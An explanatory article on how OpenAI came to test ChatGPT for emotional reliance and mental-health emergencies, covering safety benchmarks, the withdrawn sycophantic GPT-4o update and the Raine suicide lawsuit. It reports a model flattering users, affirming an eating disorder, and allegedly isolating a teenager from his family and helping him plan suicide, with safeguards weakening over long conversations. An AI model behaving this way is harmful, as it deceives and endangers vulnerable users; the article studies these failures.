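# How OpenAI came to treat emotional reliance and mental-health crises as hazards of ChatGPT

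## What OpenAI tested for before August 2025

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI launched in November 2022. It answers typed or spoken messages using a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. In the spring of 2025, about 500 million people used it each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At that scale, even if only one user in ten thousand got a harmful reply in a given week, 50,000 people would be affected.

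In October 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that it was adding emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to the standard safety tests it runs on its models. Emotional reliance is the company's term for unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. The second category covers signs of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (a state of abnormally high energy and mood). The standard tests had already covered suicide and self-harm for years.

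### How a chat model takes shape

OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) divides work on a model into pre-training, post-training, evaluation before deployment, and monitoring afterwards.

In pre-training, the model learns patterns from an enormous body of text. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), that text comes from the public internet, partners, and OpenAI's own users and trainers. The resulting model is good at continuing a passage but poor at holding a conversation. Given a question, it may well produce five more, because lists of questions are common on the web.

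Post-training turns this raw model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. OpenAI starts with supervised fine-tuning on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes responses to prompts, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The relative weight of these signals shapes the model's behaviour, so changing the balance can alter how the model treats users while leaving its knowledge much the same.

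OpenAI can repeat a model's post-training without retraining it from scratch, and often does. It put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to it in the first year, all focused on personality and helpfulness, without changing its name.

In August 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. The GPT-5 family includes GPT-5 Thinking, which reasons before it replies, and GPT-5 Instant, the faster chat model used by default. OpenAI later compared two versions of Instant, dated 15 August 2025 (the August GPT-5) and 3 October 2025 (the October GPT-5).

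### System cards and baseline tests

When OpenAI makes a big release, it publishes a system card, a document that reports the model's safety tests. OpenAI chose the word "system" because ChatGPT users interact with a model together with the filters, monitors and rules that the company puts around it. When OpenAI released two models that anyone could download and run, it published a model card instead (OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025)), because other people would build the systems around them and decide how to keep those systems safe.

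Much of a typical card covers baseline safety testing, the standard set of evaluations that a model goes through before release. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published in July of that year, the set included:

- disallowed content, meaning requests for things OpenAI's policies forbid
- jailbreaks, meaning prompts that try to trick a model out of its refusals
- hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods as fact
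- images combined with disallowed requests
- performance in different languages
- social bias

A separate programme, the Preparedness Framework, deals with the most severe dangers. In 2025 it tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cyber capabilities, and AI's ability to improve itself.

In May 2025 OpenAI said that, besides baseline tests, its checks before a launch included tests of general usefulness, hands-on sessions in which staff formed an impression of the model (called "vibe checks" internally), red teaming (hired or in-house attackers looking for weaknesses), and a small trial with real users. The safety tests could block a launch, and they dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about suicide or health. It measured hallucination and deception too, but used those results more to follow progress than to stop a release.

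### What a not_unsafe score measures

The main measure for disallowed content is called not_unsafe. OpenAI takes a stored conversation, has the model under test write the next reply, and has another language model, the grader, check that reply against the relevant OpenAI policy. The score is the share of replies that break no rule, so 0.850 means that 85% of replies passed.

The not_unsafe score sets only a minimum standard. A cold or useless reply to a frightened person can pass if it contains nothing the policy forbids. The grader can also be wrong, and OpenAI's tables from the summer of 2025 give no error rate for it. A more basic limit is that the score depends entirely on the policy behind it. If no policy category covers a behaviour, no test conversation targets it and no score measures it.

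The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes internal tests that OpenAI built to measure whether the model produced hate speech, self-harm advice or illicit advice. OpenAI gave the model prompts designed to elicit such content, then used classifiers and human analysis to label the responses. The tests were partly meant to compare successive versions of a model during training.

### Why OpenAI moved to harder conversations

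By mid-2025, OpenAI's older test set, which it calls Standard, provided little useful information. OpenAI reported in July that ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on the web, scored a perfect 1.000 in six of the eight Standard categories and at least 0.988 in the other two. OpenAI calls this saturation. On its public page of safety results, which eWeek quoted, the company explained that older methods become "ineffective at showing meaningful differences" as models become more capable.

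OpenAI therefore introduced a second set, the Production Benchmarks, in the July card. ("Production" means the live service.) The new conversations resemble real use, run over many turns and are less straightforward than the old ones. OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing the Standard results.

OpenAI's older Standard test missed GPT-4o's failures on self-harm. In scores OpenAI published in August 2025, the model got 1.000 for self-harm on that test. On the Production Benchmarks, which use harder conversations and split self-harm into intent and instructions, it scored 0.849 and 0.735 respectively. About one reply in four in the instructions category broke OpenAI's policy.

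These failure rates do not describe ordinary use, and OpenAI became clearer about that over time. In July 2025 it called the test conversations representative of production data. By that autumn it described them as difficult examples from production, built around cases that existing models handled badly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) adds that the conversations are typically very long and already contain undesired replies from earlier models. In 2026 OpenAI estimated from a sample resembling everyday traffic that 99.95% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's replies would comply with its harassment policy, whereas the August GPT-5 scored 0.653 on the harassment category of the Production Benchmarks. The models differ, but most of the difference in results surely comes from the choice of conversations.

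### The categories at GPT-5's launch

The Production Benchmarks had eleven categories when GPT-5 launched in August 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, marks later additions with an asterisk. The table below lists the eleven unmarked categories, with not_unsafe scores for the outgoing default model and its successor.

| Category | GPT-4o | August GPT-5 |
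| --- | --- | --- |
| non-violent hate | 0.882 | 0.800 |
| hate/threatening | 0.867 | 0.780 |
| harassment/threatening | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| extremism | 0.919 | 0.933 |
| personal data | 0.860 | 0.876 |
| sexual/illicit (later sexual/exploitative) | 0.927 | 0.785 |
| sexual/minors | 0.939 | 0.906 |
| illicit/nonviolent | 0.573 | 0.720 |
| illicit/violent | 0.633 | 0.782 |
| self-harm/intent | 0.849 | 0.874 |
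| self-harm/instructions | 0.735 | 0.805 |

The two columns come from documents published twelve weeks apart, and the test conversations may have changed in between, so small differences mean little. Still, the newer model did better on self-harm and illicit advice, and worse on hate, harassment and sexual content.

Emotional reliance, psychosis and mania do not appear in the list. The Production Benchmarks were harder than the Standard Benchmarks they replaced, but they did not cover a wider range of harms. The older set already included hate, sexual content, personal data, illicit advice and self-harm, grouped into broader categories. Nearly all of the categories describe something a user might ask for and should not get. A man who believes he has been chosen for a secret mission and asks ChatGPT to help him plan it may never request anything on the list, and the same is true of someone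 who talks to the chatbot every evening and has stopped calling friends.

In August, OpenAI already had a method that could test for such cases, but it had no categories for them. The tests it added in October use the same metric and the same kind of difficult conversation as the other eleven.

### From an incident to a release decision

Engineers who work on aircraft, medical devices and railway signals call a potential source of harm a hazard. They distinguish it from the harm itself, such as an injury or death, and from the risk, which combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. When they identify a hazard, they record it in a log, assign it an owner, and keep it there until they have dealt with it.

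Suppose a hospital's infusion pump sometimes registers one key press as two, and a patient receives ten times the intended dose. The ward's report is the field incident. The manufacturer identifies the hazard as an overdose caused by a doubled key press. It then writes a requirement, for instance that the pump must ignore a second press within a fraction of a second, and builds a test that presses the key thousands of times. Finally, it blocks the release of any new version of the pump's software that fails the test.

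An incident leads to a safeguard only if the company names the hazard, writes a requirement for it, tests models against that requirement, and can delay a release that fails. The requirement defines what passing means, and the test shows whether a model meets it. If a failed test cannot delay a release, the test only provides information.

OpenAI does not describe its process in these terms, but they fit it reasonably well. By August 2025, self-harm instructions had gone through most of the steps. The policy explicitly prohibited them, the benchmarks scored them, and questions about suicide came under the same heading as the tests that could block a launch. The published tables give scores without a pass mark, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 0.805 on self-harm instructions passed comfortably or barely.

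That last link has another problem. A release decision concerns one particular version of a model, but according to *Silent Updates* (2026), a critical study of what AI developers disclose about their deployed models, GPT-5's system card does not identify one. The card lists scores under family names such as gpt-5-main, while OpenAI offers software developers dated versions. An outside auditor therefore cannot match the published safety scores to a version that is open to testing. The October addendum is better in this respect because it compares versions by date.

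OpenAI named emotional reliance as a possible risk in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), after early testers had used language that might indicate a bond with the model, and said that it intended to study the risk further. In May 2025, nine months later, OpenAI acknowledged that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its process for releasing models.

It is less clear whether OpenAI tested for psychosis and mania. OpenAI later recalled that GPT-5's system card had mentioned its work on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5 had cut the rate of non-ideal responses in mental-health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. That figure implies that OpenAI had some way of counting such responses that was not among the eleven categories it reported for the August model.

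## Early warnings from research, a withdrawn update and press reports

### The 2024 warning

OpenAI raised concerns about emotional reliance in the *GPT-4o System Card* of 8 August 2024, after giving the model a new voice mode. GPT-4o could answer a spoken question in as little as 232 milliseconds, about as fast as a person in conversation. OpenAI warned that such a lifelike voice might lead people to attribute human qualities to the model and trust it more than they should. Early testers had made remarks that suggested a bond with it, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI considered these remarks harmless in themselves but wanted to know what might follow over longer periods.

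It also suggested that people who socialise with a model may feel less need for other people, which might help someone lonely but damage healthy relationships. Manners could also change, because ChatGPT lets users interrupt at any moment, which people generally dislike from each other. OpenAI saw a risk in some of the product's most attractive features too, because a model that completes tasks and remembers personal details is easy to depend on.

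All this appeared in a chapter on societal impacts, next to passages on health and science. In the safety chapter, OpenAI described most risks along with a countermeasure and a test result. For instance, to stop the model from imitating someone's voice, it limited GPT-4o to preset voices and built a detector that, by its account, caught every meaningful deviation in internal tests. OpenAI described emotional reliance without giving a countermeasure or a test result.

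OpenAI did follow up with participants when it tested persuasion for the same system card. In a study of more than 3,800 people, it measured whether audio clips and conversations with GPT-4o's voice changed their political preferences, and it asked them again a week later. Persuasion was then one of four risks in the Preparedness Framework that could hold back a release if rated high, and emotional reliance was not among them.

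Researchers outside OpenAI had found signs of emotional dependence on companion chatbots, which companies sell as friends or partners. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts about mental health from a Reddit forum for users of one such product, Replika, and found patterns of this dependence. It was unclear how far the finding applied to ChatGPT, a general assistant. By February 2025, researchers could measure how human-like ChatGPT's behaviour was. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, counted human-like behaviours in the messages of four chat models, including GPT-4o, and found that more than half of each model's messages validated the user.

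### What OpenAI found in real conversations

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies of what they called affective use, meaning using a chatbot for emotional reasons such as seeking support or managing one's mood. One study examined real ChatGPT conversations, and the other was a randomised trial.

For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about each conversation, so that they could avoid reading private conversations themselves. The model started with five broad questions, on loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence. If the answer to any of these was positive, it moved on to the related questions from a set of 20 narrower ones. Some of these concerned the user, such as whether the person seemed distressed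 when the chatbot was unavailable. Others concerned ChatGPT, such as whether it used pet names or made clingy demands.

The researchers compared two groups of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, the real-time spoken version of ChatGPT. Anyone who ranked among the top 1,000 voice users by message count on any day became a "power user" and stayed in that group until the study ended. The control group was a random sample of voice users. The team ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations, and 4,076 people answered a survey.

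Most people showed very little emotional engagement. Among roughly 6,000 power users who talked mainly in English, the majority rarely triggered most of the classifiers for emotional cues, for example in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Rates climbed steeply in the top tenth, and for a few people more than half of conversations contained a given cue. Survey respondents who regarded ChatGPT as a friend had more such conversations than others, though this comparison covered only about 400 people. Over time, most power users' rates stayed flat or fell. A small group's rates rose, and Phang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else in those people's lives was the cause.

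*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the study for general readers, gives as its leading finding that emotional engagement is rare. That is a fair description of the conversations, but at ChatGPT's scale even a small share of them could involve a great many people. The study also could not supply a rate for ChatGPT as a whole, because its main analysis covered only spoken conversations and deliberately included the heaviest users. The summary gives the size of the analysis as nearly 40 million interactions, which probably refers to the 36 million classifications, about twelve for each conversation.

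### What the randomised trial could show

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the trial in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The team recruited 2,539 adults, of whom 981 finished. They gave each participant an account running GPT-4o and told them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of ChatGPT with three kinds of task. The versions were text, a neutral and professional voice, and an engaging, more expressive voice. Some participants got a personal topic each day (such as what they were grateful for), some got an impersonal one, and the rest talked about whatever they liked.

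The table below shows how daily time with the chatbot related to the four outcomes, which the team measured with questionnaires. A positive coefficient means that people who spent more time per day had higher scores at the end, after the researchers adjusted for starting scores, age, gender and condition.

| Outcome | Scale | Coefficient for daily time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| loneliness | 1 to 4 | 0.03 |
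| socialising with real people | 0 to 5 | −0.05 |
| emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | 0.10 |
| problematic use, such as compulsive use | 1 to 5 | 0.04 |

All four associations are unfavourable, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for any of them (p < 0.0001). The results for the different versions of ChatGPT are more mixed. Among people who spent the same time on ChatGPT each day, those who used either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. That advantage faded as daily time grew, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. Among heavier users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence. These results do not support the assumption that intimate talk produces attachment and practical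 talk does not.

The researchers randomly assigned only the version of ChatGPT and the kind of task, so the trial supports claims about cause only for those two things. Participants decided how long to talk, so the link between heavy use and loneliness could run in either direction. Phang and colleagues found hints of both in the trial data. People who socialised less at the start used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), and people who used it more socialised less by the end (−0.217).

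Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, as did socialising. Because every group used a chatbot, Fang and colleagues could not rule out holidays or the season as the explanation. They first measured emotional dependence at the end of the first week, so they could not detect any that developed before then. More than 60% of recruits did not finish the study, which could have biased the results if they differed from those who did.

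I think the most important limitation is how little the participants used ChatGPT. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to ChatGPT for hours every night. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly study vulnerable users, and none of the outcomes or broad questions in either study concerned delusions or mania.

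### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Phang and colleagues also warned that a chatbot might exploit social cues such as flattery and mirroring to win higher ratings from its users. OpenAI ran into this problem about a month later.

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, the company knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

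The update had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their own interest. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI that cites Bloomberg, one user posed as a person with an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating the symptoms, which ChatGPT supplied. OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company named mental health and emotional over-reliance among its safety concerns.

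According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal, used to rate the model's replies during training, that drew on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

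A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user plans to put all his savings into a friend's restaurant, and the model drafts a frank reply and a flattering one. The frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and the flattering one 0.5. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favour flattery, so on the feedback signal the frank reply scores 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. If the primary signal carries 90% of the weight, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.54. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

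The update passed nearly every check. Offline evaluations, which run a model on stored prompts, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so a model that had learned from that feedback to please users was likely to score well.

Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but nobody had asked the testers to look for it and no pre-release test tracked it. The company gave its favourable metrics more weight than the testers' unease, and later described this as "the wrong call".

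OpenAI admitted in its short first public explanation that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin" on his blog. Two days later OpenAI published the fuller account that supplies most of the details above, and Willison compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage.

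Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* places the episode in a month when OpenAI was loosening its safety process. By 10 April, according to the Financial Times, the company had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. On 15 April it removed mass manipulation from the risks it assesses before release under its Preparedness Framework. Neither decision probably explains the failure. Extra weeks of testing would have helped only if the tests had covered sycophancy, and the earlier persuasion tests had measured political opinions.

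In the fuller account, OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception and other behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only a tester's impression. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, but it made no commitment of either kind on emotional reliance.

The company also wrote that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" much more than they had a year earlier. It said this use had not been a primary focus but would become a more meaningful part of its safety work.

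### Reports of delusions

Over the following months, journalists reported on people who had lost touch with reality during long conversations with ChatGPT. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT* (2025) mentions months of scrutiny and accounts of delusions, dependency and emotional crises after prolonged use. The press called the phenomenon "AI psychosis", which is not a psychiatric diagnosis. In *Delusional Thinking*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Frank Landymore complained that OpenAI had answered such reports with the same statement for more than a month.

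In March, Fang and colleagues had noted earlier research in which chatbots mirrored the emotional tone of a user's messages and tended to echo users' beliefs over factual truth. For most people, this is usually a nuisance, but it could plausibly strengthen a delusion. If a woman suspects that her neighbours are sending her signals, and ChatGPT treats the idea as interesting and asks what the signals mean, her next message will start from a slightly firmer belief, and the model will respond to that. Platformer, a technology newsletter, later directly linked ChatGPT's sycophancy in April to users' spirals of delusion.

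Reports like these can show that something happens, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens and seldom settle the cause. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep little, feel full of ideas and talk to anyone, including a chatbot. The long conversations are then a symptom of the illness, though they may also make it worse. Platformer left open how far chatbots trigger or aggravate these conditions.

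The timing also makes it hard to blame the April update alone. Landymore describes reports still mounting in the summer, long after OpenAI had restored the earlier version of GPT-4o. Some of them may have concerned older conversations, or reporters may have been catching up. But when OpenAI admitted to a failure, it blamed "our 4o model", not just the version it had withdrawn.

### What OpenAI admitted in August 2025

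OpenAI made that admission on 4 August in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), writing that there had been instances in which GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". It called these instances rare but gave no figure.

OpenAI conceded that GPT-4o had failed to detect signs of trouble, but did not say that the model had caused or worsened anyone's delusions. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) nevertheless announced that OpenAI had "finally acknowledged ChatGPT is harming vulnerable users". To support this, it joined OpenAI's sentence about delusion to an earlier one about the model being too agreeable, but that earlier sentence described the withdrawn update.

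The post announced several changes:

- ChatGPT would show reminders to take a break during long sessions, starting that day.
- On a high-stakes personal decision, such as whether to leave a partner, it would soon help the user weigh the options without giving a verdict.
- OpenAI was developing tools to detect signs of distress, so that ChatGPT could respond properly and direct people to evidence-based help.
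- An advisory group would bring in experts on mental health, youth development and the design of human-computer interaction.

The most important item for testing was the work OpenAI had done with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries to write scoring guides for complex, multi-turn conversations. These guides describe what a good reply looks like, which an automatic grader needs before it can score anything.

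OpenAI also wrote that it did not aim to hold people's attention, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. It did look at whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, which it took as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. But a person who has become dependent on ChatGPT also comes back every day, so a count of returning users does not separate dependent users from those who simply find it useful. The Decoder, a German news site about AI, later drew attention to a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 that described interactions with real people as competition for ChatGPT. One line in a strategy paper is weak evidence of how the company trained its models, but it is in tension with the August post.

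Three days after the post, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and the reaction showed how attached some users had become to the old model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests that followed, quotes people who mourned GPT-4o as a lost friend. One had named the chatbot Rui and felt that Rui could not exist without GPT-4o. OpenAI had some warning of this reaction. In the survey of November 2024, Phang and colleagues had found that users were sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, with slightly more distress among the heaviest users. The protests also show a difficulty in protecting people from attachment, since abruptly removing a model they are attached to can hurt them too.

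### From studying the hazard to testing for it

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published a little over three months after the company withdrew the April update, describes how OpenAI trained the new model to be less sycophantic. Researchers scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, and OpenAI used the scores as a reward signal in training. On the sycophancy test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the new default model 0.052 and GPT-5 Thinking 0.040. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with the default model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

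The same card discusses emotional dependency and mental distress in one paragraph and reports no scores for them. OpenAI called these areas "particularly challenging to measure", partly because they were important but seemed to be uncommon. It was asking clinicians and researchers for feedback on its methods and its definitions of concerning interactions, and it promised to develop reliable benchmarks and share more soon. The card came out one day less than a year after the GPT-4o card, which had announced further study of emotional reliance.

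The rarity of conversations involving attachment or delusion only partly excuses the missing tests. Rare problems are hard to count on the live service, because researchers have to search an enormous number of conversations to find a few hundred cases. But a pre-release test does not need a representative sample. OpenAI already filled its Production Benchmarks with unusually difficult conversations, and it could have added some of this kind.

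Deciding what counts as a failure was harder. A reply containing instructions for a crime clearly breaks a rule, but it is much less obvious when a warm reply to a lonely person becomes unhealthy, and a single reply may look fine even if a hundred like it do damage. Phang and colleagues had written in the spring that harm from repeated use may not occur within any one conversation. They asked whether measures of individual exchanges could predict later effects on a person, but nobody had answered that question by August.

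By the spring of 2025, OpenAI could have had a rough release test for emotional reliance by setting a threshold on checks that researchers had already developed. Phang and colleagues had written automatic checks for clingy demands by the chatbot and published the prompts. Fang and colleagues had scored GPT-4o's messages for 18 helpful or improper behaviours, and found signs of ignoring the user's boundaries in about 14% of the engaging voice's messages and 3% of the text version's. OpenAI staff co-wrote both papers. The checks would not have covered delusions, which neither paper examined.

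OpenAI had named emotional reliance as a hazard in 2024, studied it with outside researchers and developed some of the tools for measuring it, but had not yet made it a criterion for releasing models. It did not publicly address delusions until much later, after sycophancy had embarrassed the company and the press had reported on users in crisis. For both hazards, it had yet to publish a rule on which replies were unacceptable or a test that new models had to pass.

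The test sets that OpenAI added in October use the simpler method of checking replies against a written policy and do not try to measure the effect on the user. OpenAI had planned to say more about its work on distress after its next major update. But in late August, when the parents of a teenager named Adam Raine sued the company, it wrote that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises had made it important to speak sooner.

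## The Raine lawsuit and safeguards that weaken in long conversations

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high-school student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. They alleged that ChatGPT had made their son dependent on it and then helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the family quoted his conversations selectively.

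### What the family alleged

The *Raine v. OpenAI complaint* (2025) names as defendants OpenAI's nonprofit parent, two subsidiaries, the chief executive Sam Altman, and a number of employees and investors whom the family could not yet identify. Lawyers from the firm Edelson and the Tech Justice Law Project set out seven causes of action:

- strict liability for a defective design
- strict liability for failing to warn users
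- negligent design
- negligent failure to warn
- breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, partly for acting as an unlicensed therapist
- wrongful death, which is the parents' claim for their own loss
- a survival action, which carries on the claims Adam could have brought had he lived

Unlike a negligence claim, a strict liability claim over a defective product does not require proof that the company failed to take reasonable care. The Raines' lawyers summarise California law as treating a design as defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. They argue that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, fails both tests. The strict liability claims depend on ChatGPT counting as a product, and the lawyers hedge by also calling it "product-like software".

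Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry, history and Spanish. In October he used it to study California's driving rules. By late autumn he was telling it that he felt lonely and anxious and had felt nothing when his dog and his grandmother died. According to the family, ChatGPT replied with sympathy and open-ended questions and did not suggest a mental health professional. In December he wrote that he found the thought of suicide calming.

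The Raines say ChatGPT then took the place of the people around him. When Adam wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". In March, after he described a difficult talk with his mother, it advised him not to open up to her for now. He told ChatGPT that nobody else knew about his suicide attempts. The family also alleges that it gave him information about methods, discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led someone to step in, and offered to help him write a note to his parents. If the account is accurate, Adam's relationship with ChatGPT fits what OpenAI means by emotional reliance.

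### What the monitoring figures can show

The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems followed Adam's decline in real time and never stopped a conversation. They give these figures:

| Measure | Figure in the complaint |
| --- | --- |
| Adam's mentions of suicide | 213 |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 |
| messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| flagged messages scoring over 50% confidence | 181 |
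| flagged messages scoring over 90% confidence | 23 |
| flagged messages per week, December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| flagged messages per week, April 2025 | more than 20 |
| average daily use by March 2025 | 3.7 hours |
| share of conversations with mental health themes | 67% |

It is unclear where the scores come from. Adam's parents found the conversations by searching his devices, and when they sued, they could not yet demand OpenAI's internal records. Their lawyers may have run his messages through OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier for harmful content that the company also offers to outside developers. In that case, the scores would show what OpenAI's tool could detect, and the family would still have to prove what OpenAI recorded at the time.

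More than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or lower, so a system that interrupted Adam at every flag would have acted on many uncertain signals. ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions of suicide do not measure encouragement, because the count would include replies that gave a suicide hotline's number. The rise from two or three flags a week to more than 20 was a clearer warning sign, and even a crude weekly count could have prompted a person to look.

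According to the complaint, a photograph that Adam uploaded hours before his death scored 0% for self-harm risk, although he had been writing about suicide for months. A classifier that scores each item separately cannot use that history. The Raines say that OpenAI could analyse whole conversations, but they describe what this "would have revealed", which suggests that nobody had analysed Adam's.

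### The design choices the family blamed

The Raines blame several features of GPT-4o for their son's dependence. Memory, which OpenAI switched on by default, stored details about him and shaped later replies. The model wrote in the first person and expressed empathy with phrases such as "I understand". It flattered and validated him, was available at any hour, and often ended a reply with an offer to keep talking. The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI chose these features to hold users' attention, and contrast them with ChatGPT's outright refusal to reproduce a copyrighted book.

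The family quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" as evidence of flattery. But OpenAI was describing an update it began rolling out on 24 April, 13 days after Adam died, so the admission cannot describe the version he used. OpenAI's broader admission of 4 August would have been better evidence.

The lawyers also allege that Altman brought GPT-4o's launch forward to 13 May 2024, one day before a Google event, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety work into a week. They argue that OpenAI tested isolated prompts while selling a product built for long conversations, citing the model's perfect score for self-harm instructions on the old Standard test and its 73.5% on the Production Benchmarks. The gap is real, but it does not isolate the effect of length, because the newer test's conversations are harder as well as longer.

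### What OpenAI admitted on the same day

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on the day the Raines sued. Justin Hendrix, the editor of a site on technology and democracy, writes in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2025) that it came out after the first news reports of the suit. The post does not mention the family.

OpenAI said that it had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language, that classifiers blocked some replies that broke its rules, and that ChatGPT referred people who expressed suicidal intent to a crisis line. When a user seemed to be planning to hurt someone else, a small team of reviewers could read the conversation and alert the police if the threat was imminent. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy.

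The company then conceded that these safeguards work best in short, common exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

OpenAI did not explain why this happens, but the way chat models work suggests several causes. A chat model continues the text it is given, and after weeks of intimate talk that text includes hundreds of its own sympathetic replies, which act as examples for its next reply. A sudden, firm referral to a doctor fits that pattern poorly, and one lax reply makes the next one more likely.

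Training may contribute too. If most of the conversations used in reinforcement learning are short, the model has had little training on dangerous requests that come after 200 friendly messages. A model can also process only a limited amount of text at once, so an early mention of suicide may be cut off, or may have little influence among tens of thousands of later words. In a new chat, the model may not have access to that mention unless the memory feature has saved it. OpenAI said it was researching how to keep safeguards working from one chat to the next.

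Longer use would produce more failures even if the safeguards did not weaken. If each reply in a risky conversation had a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, regardless of what came before, the chance of at least one unsafe reply would be about 1% over 10 replies and about 26% over 300. Adam was sending more than 300 messages a day in his final weeks, according to his family. If the chance of failure per reply also increases as a conversation goes on, the overall risk rises faster.

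To separate these effects, OpenAI would need to send the same request after 5, 50 and 500 messages and compare the failure rates. Its post gives no failure rate for conversations of any length. Fortune (2025) reported that an outside study of chatbots' answers to questions about suicide, published around the time of the lawsuit, had not tested exchanges of more than one turn. Six months later, OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it had new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

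### Other gaps and a claim of progress

In the August post, OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes let harmful content through because they underestimated its severity, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. The company had concentrated on acute self-harm and paid less attention to other kinds of distress. For example, if a user who had not slept for two nights felt invincible and announced that they could drive around the clock, ChatGPT might treat this as play, respond with curiosity and reinforce the belief. OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-5 that would bring the person back to reality, in this case by explaining the danger and recommending rest. Two months later, it added this kind of emergency to its standard tests.

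OpenAI planned to give users in crisis one-click access to emergency services and was exploring ways to reach a therapist or a trusted contact. It promised parental controls for teenagers and acknowledged that it had originally defined a single ideal behaviour for ChatGPT with users of every age.

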